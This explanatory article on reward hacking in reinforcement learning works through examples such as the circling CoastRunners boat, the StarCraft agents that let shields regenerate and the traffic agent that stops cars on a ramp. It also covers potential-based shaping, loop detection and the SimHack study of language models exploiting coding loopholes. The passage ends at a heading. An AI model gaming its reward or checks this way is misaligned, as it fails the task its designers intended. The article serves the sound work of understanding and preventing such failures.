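# Unintended behaviour of reinforcement learners in simulated environments, and how far it can be predicted

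## Agents, environments, rewards and what counts as a prediction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Agents fail many times as they learn, so researchers train most of them in simulators, such as video games or computer models of traffic, where a crash does no physical damage. Some of these agents earn a high reward while behaving in a way that nobody wanted. In the best-known case, a boat in a racing game goes round in circles hitting the same targets and never finishes the race.

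Researchers mostly pass such stories on as anecdotes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour across machine learning, including some triumphs and many failures of this kind. Anyone who has watched the boat circle can easily see why it does so. It is harder to say how much of the behaviour somebody could have predicted before training from the simulator's rules, the reward and the learning method, and doing so requires an exact description of all three.

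### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

An agent and its environment are usually described as a Markov decision process, a model that came out of operations research in the 1950s. For example, a robot that carries parcels from a depot to a customer's door is always in one of three states: at the depot, in the corridor or at the door. At the depot it has two actions, leaving by the corridor or across the yard. In the corridor it can go on or turn back. At the door it hands over the parcel and returns to the depot, where the next parcel is waiting.

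The transition model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Going on from the corridor leads to the door with probability 1. If the gate in the yard is open one time in five, at random, leaving across the yard leads to the door with probability 0.2 and keeps the robot at the depot with probability 0.8. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the model's assumptions, along with stationarity, which means that the probabilities stay the same at every time step.

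The environment consists of the states, actions and transition model, but not the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses "task" for the other part, which includes the reward but not the transition model. Separating the two makes it possible to vary the reward while the environment stays fixed, or vice versa.

A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent receives, each multiplied by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two, which gives the agent an effective horizon of about ten steps. A policy's score is its return, averaged over any randomness.

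### Return as reward times visits

There is a second way to compute the return, and it makes comparisons much easier. For each pair of a state and an action, take the probability that the robot is in that state and chooses that action at step 0, at step 1, at step 2 and so on, multiply each probability by the matching power of the discount factor, and add up. The result is the pair's discounted visit count. Writing R(s, a) for the reward and F(s, a) for the visit count,

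return = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state s and an action a. The proof in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) takes a few lines. The average reward at any one step is a sum over pairs of probability times reward; add these up over time, swap the order of the two sums, and everything that multiplies a given pair's reward turns out to be its visit count. Many papers multiply the counts by one minus the discount factor, so that they sum to 1, and call the result an occupancy measure. The ranking of policies stays the same.

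Suppose the designers want parcels handed over. The intended reward, the measure of what they want, is then 1 for each hand-over and 0 for everything else. But they have no sensor at the customer's door. They have one where the corridor leaves the depot, so they train the robot on a reward of 1 for each departure by the corridor. That is the proxy reward. A robot that makes the full round through the corridor departs at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on, which gives a discounted count of 1 + 0.729 + 0.531 + … = 3.69, and it hands over parcels at steps 2, 5, 8 and so on, which gives 2.99. The other policies go the same way:

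| Policy | Departures by the corridor (proxy return) | Hand-overs (intended return) |
|---|---|---|
| Full round through the corridor | 3.69 | 2.99 |
| Into the corridor, turn back, leave again | 5.26 | 0 |
| Across the yard, gate always open | 0 | 4.74 |
| Across the yard, gate open one time in five | 0 | 1.53 |

The proxy reward ranks turning back above the full round, and the intended reward ranks it below. A pair of policies that two measures rank in opposite orders is a value inversion. Visit counts make inversions easy to find because the counts depend only on the policy and the environment, so one can count once and weight the same counts by either reward. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the occupancies that policies can reach in a fixed environment as filling a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Choosing a reward then amounts to choosing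 a direction in which to go as far as the solid allows.

To compare two environments, one keeps the rewards fixed and repeats the count. Suppose the simulator leaves out the gate, so that the yard is always free. Under the intended reward, the yard then returns 4.74 and the corridor 2.99, whereas in the real building the yard returns only 1.53 and the corridor still 2.99. This is also a value inversion, even though nothing is wrong with the reward. Environments are harder to compare than rewards, however. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out, the return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, since changing one probability alters where the agent is at every later step. For example, when the gate is open a fifth as often, the yard's return falls to about a third rather than a fifth, because a robot that finds the gate shut loses one step and tries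 again.

### What the agent trains on and what it learns

Designers use proxies despite knowing the risks, usually because they have to. Dharna and colleagues give the dungeon game NetHack as an example. To win, a player must bring an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon back to the surface. This happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from, so designers commonly train agents on the game score.

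Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that fails the intended task. A value inversion makes this possible, but reward hacking also requires that training actually lead to the behaviour. The inversion between turning back and the full round exists on paper even if nobody builds the robot, while reward hacking occurs only if the robot learns to turn back. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some reference policy visits, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. With the full round as the reference, turning back earns less true reward. However, the robot never receives its two rewards on the same step, so they correlate negatively across steps, even though every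 full round earns both. A definition that requires a positive correlation would therefore exclude this robot.

An optimal policy is one whose return no other policy exceeds. Under the proxy, turning back is optimal, because no other policy gets the robot back to the sensor sooner. But training may not find this policy. A robot that starts out making full rounds and hardly ever turns back by accident may never gather enough experience of the shorter loop to learn it. The algorithm can also be solving a slightly different problem from the one it is in. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses diagrams for the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, and warns that this structure may differ from the one that produces the data. So a claim about what the optimal policy does applies to a trained agent only if we also assume that training reaches that policy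 or comes close to it.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on coding problems with known loopholes. They found that the same starting policy began exploiting the loopholes at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each and the learning rate, even though the reward and the loopholes did not change.

### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

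Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two broad, overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent does something that is valid under the scoring rules but useless for their purpose. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment is too loosely constrained, so the agent avoids the challenge by exploiting a glitch or an omission. Designers usually address the first by revising the reward and the second by fixing bugs or enforcing the missing constraints. The robot that turns back is an example of a flawed reward, and the robot that learned to cross a yard without a gate is an example of a flawed environment.

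The reward and the constraints of the environment jointly specify the task, so the boundary between them is blurred. The designers could stop the agent from turning back by moving the sensor to the customer's door, which changes the reward. They could also fit the corridor with a one-way door, so that every departure by the corridor ends in a delivery and the old proxy works. The fault lay in the combination, and "flawed reward" mostly describes which part was easier to change. Dharna and colleagues draw much the same lesson from the boat race, where they think a slightly different layout of targets would probably have prevented the circling. Predicting behaviour therefore usually requires a map of the environment as well as the formula for the reward.

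### Environments that change

The calculations so far also require a fixed transition model, but in a dynamic environment the model changes. It may change independently of the agent, as it does for the taxi-driving agent in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which meets different traffic and demand in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening. It may also change in response to the agent. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) mentions recommendation policies that change how a population behaves and routing policies that move the congestion they were meant to avoid.

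The consequences of an agent's actions may also shift because other agents are learning. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the opponent learns to favour scissors. The first player then adjusts, the opponent adjusts in turn, and the problem each faces keeps changing. While the other agents' policies stay fixed, their average behaviour can be included in the transition model. Once they learn, the same action in the same state has different consequences as their policies change. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that the environment may be stationary in principle and still look non-stationary to each agent inside it.

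Whether an environment counts as dynamic depends partly on what the state includes. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* shows that a process whose probabilities change over time becomes stationary if the state includes time, although the agent may be unable to observe that part. Similarly, the users of a recommender seem to drift for no reason unless the state includes their tastes. Including them makes a change of taste an ordinary transition, which some policies cause more often than others. Without this fuller description, nobody can work out whether an agent would benefit from changing users' tastes.

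The idea of an optimal policy is also less clear when the environment responds to the policy. If each policy produces its own transition model and reward, the natural goal is a policy that is optimal in the environment it produces. Mandal calls such a policy performatively stable, and notes that a deterministic one may not exist without some limit on how sharply the environment reacts.

### Following a path from a decision to a reward

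Calculating visit counts requires numbers, but before training we often have only a rough knowledge of what affects what. An influence diagram is a drawing of that knowledge. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) traces these diagrams to Howard and Matheson's 1984 work on modelling decisions, and also requires that the arrows represent causes.

A diagram of the robot's task uses circles for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. The robot's present and next positions are circles, its action at the present position is a square, and the reward is a diamond. A dotted arrow from the present position to the action means that the robot knows where it is when it acts. Solid arrows run from the present position and the action to the next position, and from the next position to the reward, since the intended reward depends on reaching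 the door. Another circle represents the corridor lights, which come on when the robot drives in. An arrow runs from the action to the lights, and no arrow leads out of the lights.

In the drawing, one path of arrows leads from the square through the robot's next position to the reward, so the robot may be able to raise its return by influencing its position. Another path ends at the lights. The robot switches them on all day, but no policy gains reward by doing so. In the terminology of these diagrams, there can be an incentive to influence the position but not the lights. "Incentive" here describes the decision problem and does not imply that the robot wants anything.

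For Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, an arrow in such a diagram means that one thing can depend on another, though the actual dependence may be nil. A missing path therefore rules out an incentive, but the presence of a path shows only that an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which uses the diagrams expressly to predict the behaviour of trained systems, describes two further limits. The diagrams don't help in comparing the strength of two incentives, and they handle causal relations poorly when those relations change over time, as they do in many dynamic environments. The paper also defines incentives by what optimal policies do, which may differ from what learned policies do.

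### What counts as an advance prediction

An advance prediction names a specific behaviour before anyone trains the agent, such as "The robot will turn back in the corridor and leave again". "The robot will find some loophole" is too vague to count, because almost any disappointing result would confirm it. The comparison of 5.26 with 3.69 takes a few minutes and gives the same result before and after training, so the calculation alone doesn't show whether it supports a prediction or an explanation made afterwards. A statement counts as a prediction only if it could have proved wrong. Someone who already knows the behaviour can search the many true facts about a simulator for one that fits, and will usually find one.

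What the designers could have predicted depends on the information they used. From the proxy reward alone, they could have seen that hand-overs earn the robot nothing, but little else. If they had also considered the environment, they could have found the two-step loop and named the behaviour. Knowing the algorithm would have helped them judge whether the robot would find the loop, since a robot that explores very little might not. If none of this settled the question, they could have trained a few cheaper robots, measured how behaviour changed from one to the next, and extrapolated to the expensive one.

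Deng and colleagues define this last kind of prediction most exactly. In their definition, a training recipe consists of a starting policy, a set and order of problems, and settings such as the learning rate. The forecaster may study complete records of training under other recipes and sample the starting policy's behaviour before any training, but may not use any update, checkpoint or record from the target run. Because repeated runs of the same recipe differ, the forecast is a probability distribution over the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit a loophole. In their experiments, how often the starting policy already cheated did not reliably predict this step, since some policies that cheated more at the outset took longer to reach it.

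Their method predicts when a behaviour will take over, but not which behaviour it will be, because the loopholes and the way to detect their use were known before the forecasting started. An analysis of the reward and environment can identify the behaviour, but it tends not to show when training will produce it, and often leaves open whether it will at all.

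## Agents that circle to collect reward again

The boat that goes round in circles comes from CoastRunners, a racing game that OpenAI ran in 2016 through Universe, its software for training and measuring agents. Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) reports that OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games because it assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

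The agent, trained on the score, found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course in the normal way can't produce a score that high.

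An agent riding a simulated bicycle did much the same eighteen years earlier. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their report of this in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

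The third case comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles between two armies in StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The designers rewarded the agents for damage to enemy units, whether the enemy lost hit points or shield points. The shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents repeatedly passed up chances to kill Protoss units, let their shields recover and damaged them again. Killing a unit would have ended the reward for damaging it, just as crossing the finishing line would have taken the boat away from its lagoon. After the designers closed this loophole, the agents broke the simulator itself, which a later section covers.

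### Comparing a loop with the finish

A common test for this behaviour is to look for a cycle, a sequence of actions that earns a positive total reward and brings the agent back to the state it started from. The test then compares the return from repeating the cycle for ever with the return from finishing the task.

Suppose a loop pays 3 at the end of every 20 steps. Finishing takes 60 steps, pays a bonus B once and ends the episode. Writing γ for the discount factor, the two returns are

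loop = 3γ²⁰ + 3γ⁴⁰ + 3γ⁶⁰ + … = 3γ²⁰ / (1 − γ²⁰)

finish = γ⁶⁰ × B

With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth about 13.5. Each point of the bonus counts as 0.547 because it arrives after 60 steps, so finishing is the better policy only if B exceeds about 24.6. Circling a few times and then finishing is never better than both finishing immediately and circling forever, since the agent faces the same choice each time it completes the loop.

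| Discount factor | Return from the loop | Present value of one point at the finish | B must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.0018 | 231 |
| 0.98 | 6.03 | 0.298 | 20.3 |
| 0.99 | 13.5 | 0.547 | 24.6 |
| 0.999 | 148 | 0.942 | 158 |

Raising the discount factor above 0.98 makes the loop more attractive relative to finishing. At 0.999 the loop is worth nearly fifty payments of 3, compared with about four and a half at 0.99, while the present value of the single bonus less than doubles. An agent with a very short horizon also prefers the loop, because the finish is too far off to count for much. The bonus needed to make finishing optimal is lowest, at 20.25, when the discount factor is close to 0.98, so a bonus of 20 would have been too small at any discount factor.

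Many simulators end an episode after a fixed number of steps, which can change which behaviour earns the most reward. With a limit of 1,000 steps and no discounting, circling until the episode ends earns 150 points. Circling 47 times and using the last 60 steps to finish earns 141 + B, where B is the bonus for finishing, so the boat does better by finishing if B is more than 9. But no bonus, however large, makes it better to go straight to the finish, because the boat can collect 141 points first and still get the same bonus. Designers who recorded only whether the boat finished would not notice the circling.

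OpenAI's post does not give the points per target or the time the targets take to reappear, so these figures only illustrate the method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a boat race built as a miniature of CoastRunners, and its rewards can be calculated exactly. The agent moves one tile at a time around a closed track, and the designers want it to go clockwise as fast as possible. It gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile moving in the arrow's direction, and it loses 1 point on every step. An episode lasts 100 steps. The researchers also measure the agent's clockwise motion minus its anticlockwise motion, but the agent never sees this measure.

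The agent can step off an arrow tile and back on again, which takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1, or about 50 points in an episode. Driving round the track earns the same amount, so the cycle test shows that the reward doesn't favour racing, but it doesn't predict that the agent will step back and forth. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each with 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both learned to step back and forth. Presumably an agent that starts out moving at random discovers a two-tile loop long before it completes a lap, and switching to laps would then earn it no more, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

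Raising the penalty for each step fixes the earlier example, where a penalty of 0.2 turns the loop's gain of 3 points into a loss of 1. If the finishing bonus is small, the penalty also gives the agent a reason to end the episode quickly by any means, including a crash. A penalty can't fix the miniature boat race, because dithering and racing collect reward at the same rate and any penalty lowers both equally. Some cycles with positive reward are also wanted, such as driving laps in the race or the delivery robot's full round, so someone still has to decide which cycles to prevent.

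NetHack fits the test less well. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, "camped" on early levels of the dungeon, where they killed monsters repeatedly and made no progress towards the amulet. No state in NetHack recurs exactly, because the turn counter always advances, but these agents kept returning to a similar situation, with the same few levels and more monsters to kill. A dead character scores nothing more, so the probability of surviving each stretch of play affects the expected total in the same way as a discount factor. In an invented example, camping earns 10 points a stretch, after which the character survives with probability 0.99, so the expected total is 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000. Descending earns 30 points a stretch, but with a survival probability of 0.9 the expected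 total is only 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300, so camping is the better policy even though it earns a third as many points per stretch.

### Hints that cancel out

Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the bicycle for heading towards the goal because final success may be too rare to learn from, which is also why NetHack researchers use the score. Reinforcement learning researchers call such added rewards shaping. These rewards can encourage an agent to circle, but *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a general way to add them without doing so.

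In Klassen's example, an agent moves along a row of four positions towards a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 to the reward for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this indefinitely. If the designer instead assigns the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds to each move's reward the potential of the new position minus that of the old one, a move forward still gives 2 but a move back gives −4. Going forward and back then gives a total of −2, the same as under the original reward.

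In general, a potential is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Over the first three steps of a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Every other term between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which leaves a total of γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps, whatever the agent did in between. If the discount factor is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows, so the total over an endless path is −Φ(s₀).

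That amount depends only on the starting state, which the agent's policy can't affect, so every policy loses the same constant and the ranking of policies doesn't change. In any state s, the hints also lower the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. Klassen points out that the identity holds for all policies, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal too. This matters in practice because training rarely reaches an exact optimum.

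When an episode ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the total reward, and it depends on the policy. The usual safeguard is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end. Suppose a boat race ends either at the finishing line, with an intended reward of 1, or on a rock just short of it, with a reward of 0. There is no discounting, and the potential rises from 0 at the start to 10 near the finish. If the designers set the potential to zero at the line but leave it at 10 on the rock, the boat receives 10 for crashing and 1 for finishing. If they also set it to zero on the rock, the last step of a crash subtracts the 10 points, and crashing earns 0 in total. If the trainer stops the race at a time limit, such as step 1,000, the designers must either treat the cut-off as an ending with potential zero or have the algorithm estimate returns as though the race continued.

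Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, potential differences are the only additions sure to leave the optimal policies unchanged. Any other kind of hint alters what is optimal for some combination of environment and original reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result to cases where the designers have certain kinds of partial knowledge about the transitions. If they know the whole task, more changes are safe, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies. A hint outside the potential form can therefore be harmless, but designers have to check it against the particular environment.

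The theorem does not specify which potential to use. The ideal choice would be the optimal value of each state, meaning the highest return the agent can get from there, since the agent would then have little left to learn. But *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that this is circular, because finding those values requires solving the problem first. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. In a grid where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction, they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of penalised steps remaining, and used the negative of that number as the potential. A poor potential may slow learning, but it does not change which policy is optimal. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that an agent with these hints makes the same updates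 as one that gets no hints but starts with different estimates of how good each action is, so the hints act as an initial guess that experience can correct.

The bicycle and StarCraft agents can both be repaired this way, since their original designers rewarded progress but forgot to penalise its reversal. For the bicycle, the potential can be minus the distance to the goal. Riding away then loses the reward that riding towards the goal earned, and a full circle earns no net reward. For the StarCraft agents, the potential can be minus the enemy's total hit points and shield points. Damage still earns reward, but the agents lose that reward again whenever a shield recovers.

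### A score that was wrong from the start

DeepMind (2020) describes CoastRunners in the same way, presenting the points for targets as a shaping reward and noting that shaping which isn't potential-based can change the optimal policy. This diagnosis is correct. If the intended reward is for finishing and everything else in the score is an addition to it, that addition has a positive total over each loop of the lagoon, which is impossible for a potential-based reward.

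But potential-based shaping would not have stopped the boat from circling, though the description suggests it could have. Under the theorem, such shaping preserves the optimal policies of whatever reward the designers start from, and OpenAI's team started from the game's score. They had no separate reward for finishing to which the targets had been added. If they had added potential-based hints to the score, for example for progress along the course, the boat would have had the same reason to circle. In the worked example, hints would lower the return from the loop from 13.5 to 13.5 − Φ(s₀), and the return from finishing by the same amount, so B would still have to exceed 24.6.

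Leike and colleagues remark that one way to understand the fault in the miniature boat race is that its reward isn't potential-shaped. Yet a potential that depends only on the boat's position would not reward racing either, because a full lap ends where it began and the rewards added along the way cancel. The designers could instead give 3 for entering an arrow tile clockwise and subtract 3 for backing out of it. Stepping back and forth would then earn nothing from the arrows, while a lap would keep its reward. This reward is not a potential difference over positions, and it should not be, since the designers want laps to earn reward.

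Progress through a list of subgoals is easier to express as a potential. In a second experiment, which Klassen also describes, Ng and colleagues used a grid where the agent had to visit four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. They expanded the state to include which flags the agent had already collected, and made the potential rise with that number. The agent gains nothing by going back to an old flag, because the count doesn't change. A designer could treat the stretches of a racecourse in the same way, using the potential to supplement a true reward for finishing. The designer would have to write that reward first, whereas the usual convention with such games, according to Dharna and colleagues, was to train on the in-game score.

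OpenAI's suggestions would all have the agent learn its goal from something other than the score. It could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to complete the course. People could judge some of its races, and Clark and Amodei think a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could infer from many other racing games that finishing is usually the point. Clark and Amodei warn that with this last method, an agent that had only played games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little in a new setting where the stakes are higher.

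### Looking for loops in a large environment

Both the test and the theorem are easy to apply once somebody has found the loop. In a small environment without randomness, a computer can find it. Reversing the sign of every reward and treating the results as distances turns a loop with positive total reward into a round trip of negative length. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, detects these in time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions. With discounting or random transitions, designers can use a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the best achievable value of some quantity from a complete description of the states and probabilities. They could run it once on the full environment and once with the finishing line removed. If the highest return is the same both times, some optimal policy never finishes.

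These methods fail because there are too many states. Suppose a boat can be in 10,000 positions and point in 36 directions, and each of 12 targets is either standing or at one of 50 points in a countdown to its return. That makes about 10²⁶ states, not counting the other boats. An agent's designers also often lack a usable transition model. They have a program that returns the next state given the current state and an action, and they would have to reconstruct the rest. A state that includes the clock or the running score also never recurs, so a search for exact cycles would find none in NetHack and probably none in CoastRunners.

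Designers can sometimes show that no loop earns more than finishing, even without examining individual states. They can list the rewards that an agent can earn more than once, and the shortest time between two collections of each. This list is usually short even when the number of states is very large. Adding up these rewards at their fastest possible rate gives an upper limit on what any loop could earn. If finishing is worth more than that limit, no loop can earn more. If it is worth less, a loop might earn more, but the designers have to test it in the simulator, since the boat may be unable to turn tightly enough to reach the targets in time.

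They can also use the simulator to search for loops. They save a state, play on at random or with a simple planner, and look for a later state that has a higher score but otherwise differs from the saved one only in the clock. A match is a loop that the agent can follow, at least if the parts left out of the comparison don't matter. Finding no match proves little, because random play might take a very long time to hit three targets in a lagoon with the right timing. Training an agent using little compute and watching it is also a fairly good way to search, since reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward. Leike and colleagues note that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none. They wanted formal verification to complement testing, and wrote in 2017 that such methods had yet to be developed for deep reinforcement learning.

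### What the designers knew before training

In the CoastRunners case, the only recorded expectation was the OpenAI team's assumption that a high score would go along with finishing the race. That assumption was wrong, and the team explained the circling after they saw it. Randløv and Alstrøm likewise describe the circling bicycle as the outcome of their first experiments and trace it to the missing penalty. Samvelyan also explained the regenerating shields after the fact. The NetHack researchers knew that the score was a substitute for winning, but this is much less specific than predicting that agents would camp on the early levels.

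The miniature boat race comes closest to an advance prediction. Leike and colleagues built the loophole into the track on purpose, and they regard their agents' failure as expected because neither algorithm has any way to pursue a goal that its reward leaves out. They identified the behaviour before any agent showed it on this track, but they already knew it from CoastRunners, and racing and dithering earned the same reward.

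Ng and colleagues published their theorem 17 years before the CoastRunners post, and it explained why shaping rewards are dangerous when they add up to a gain around a loop. For the bicycle and StarCraft agents, designers could have identified the loop by asking whether the agent could undo its progress without penalty and earn the reward again. For CoastRunners, they would also have needed to know that the targets reappear and that three of them are close together in a lagoon. They could have learned both facts from the game before training began, but not from the reward formula, which was just the score.

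## Stopped cars and early lockdowns

A proxy reward can also go wrong when there is no loop for the agent to exploit. In one traffic simulator, an agent rewarded for a high average speed learned to stop its cars on a highway ramp so that they never merged. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported this behaviour in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, for which they trained agents on nine deliberately imperfect rewards and measured how the intended reward changed as the agents became more capable.

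### Four simulators and nine proxies

In the traffic simulator, the agent controls a few cars. The rest follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car in front. The agent receives the positions and speeds of its own cars and their immediate neighbours, and sets its cars' acceleration. The road layouts include a ramp joining a highway and a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then one.

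The COVID simulator models infections in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. In the glucose simulator, the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes, based on the last four hours of readings and doses. The fourth simulator is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and sees only the pixels on the screen. Pan and colleagues used standard algorithms for training neural networks by trial and error: PPO for traffic and COVID, SAC for glucose and IMPALA for Riverraid.

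"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts the faults in proxy rewards into three kinds. A misweighted proxy covers the same concerns as the intended reward but weights them wrongly. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time. A proxy with an error of scope measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion into side streets.

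| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the intended reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
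| COVID | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No |
| Glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

Three of the four ontological errors lowered the intended reward, compared with one of the four misweightings. Nine hand-picked proxies are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense, since a misweighted proxy still gives some weight to everything that matters.

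Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulator, and also tried other ways of making agents more capable. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy return about the same but lowered the intended return. In the COVID simulator, more testing, which gives the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, increasing network size did no harm under the misweighted proxy, but longer training on that proxy first raised the intended reward and then lowered it.

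### Why the car stops

High speeds and short commutes seem like much the same goal. Suppose ten cars have to cover 1,000 metres, and one of them starts on the ramp. If it merges, the others make room and all ten drive at 20 metres per second, so the mean speed is 20 and the mean travel time is 50 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the nine others drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 40 seconds. The tenth car has a speed of 0 and is still waiting when the episode ends after 300 seconds. This gives

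mean speed = (9 × 25 + 0) / 10 = 22.5 metres per second

mean time = (9 × 40 + 300) / 10 = 66 seconds

Stopping the car raises the mean speed but also the mean travel time, so the two policies form a value inversion. A stationary car lowers the mean speed by the same amount however long it stands, while each extra second adds to the mean travel time. In this example, stopping becomes worse for commuters once the tenth car's travel time exceeds 140 seconds.

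Stopping is the best policy under the proxy only if the highway traffic is fast enough. If the highway cars drive at speed w when nobody merges, the mean speed with one car stopped is 0.9w, which is more than 20 only if w is more than about 22.2. As w rises past that value, the optimal policy switches from merging to stopping, and the mean time jumps from 50 seconds to about 70 seconds. This happens without any abrupt change in the traffic or the reward, because the two policies have almost equal proxy returns near that value but very different intended returns.

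The experiments varied the size of the neural network and kept the traffic the same. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, so their gain in speed outweighed the loss from the stopped cars. It is less obvious why the smaller networks didn't learn this policy, since stopping is easy.

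### Early restrictions and the price of insulin

In the COVID simulator, Pan and colleagues used a proxy reward that covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger network raised restrictions much sooner than the smaller one, while few patients were in intensive care. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. The policy still counts as a failure because the intended reward includes the political cost of imposing strict rules when the public sees little sign of an epidemic, though some people would consider it the better policy.

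The glucose result also depends on whose interests the intended reward represents. The proxy was a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the intended reward was the expected cost to a patient who has to limit spending. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit, and the larger networks' treatment cost more overall.

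Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later used a glucose simulator with the roles reversed. Their proxy prioritised saving money on insulin, while the intended reward was the patient's health. Training on this proxy also led to reward hacking, and the patient fared far worse than under an ordinary dosing policy.

In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the intended reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, gaining points by passing more checkpoints. Some agents found a bug that halts the plane; a later section covers this bug.

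### Correlations and detectors

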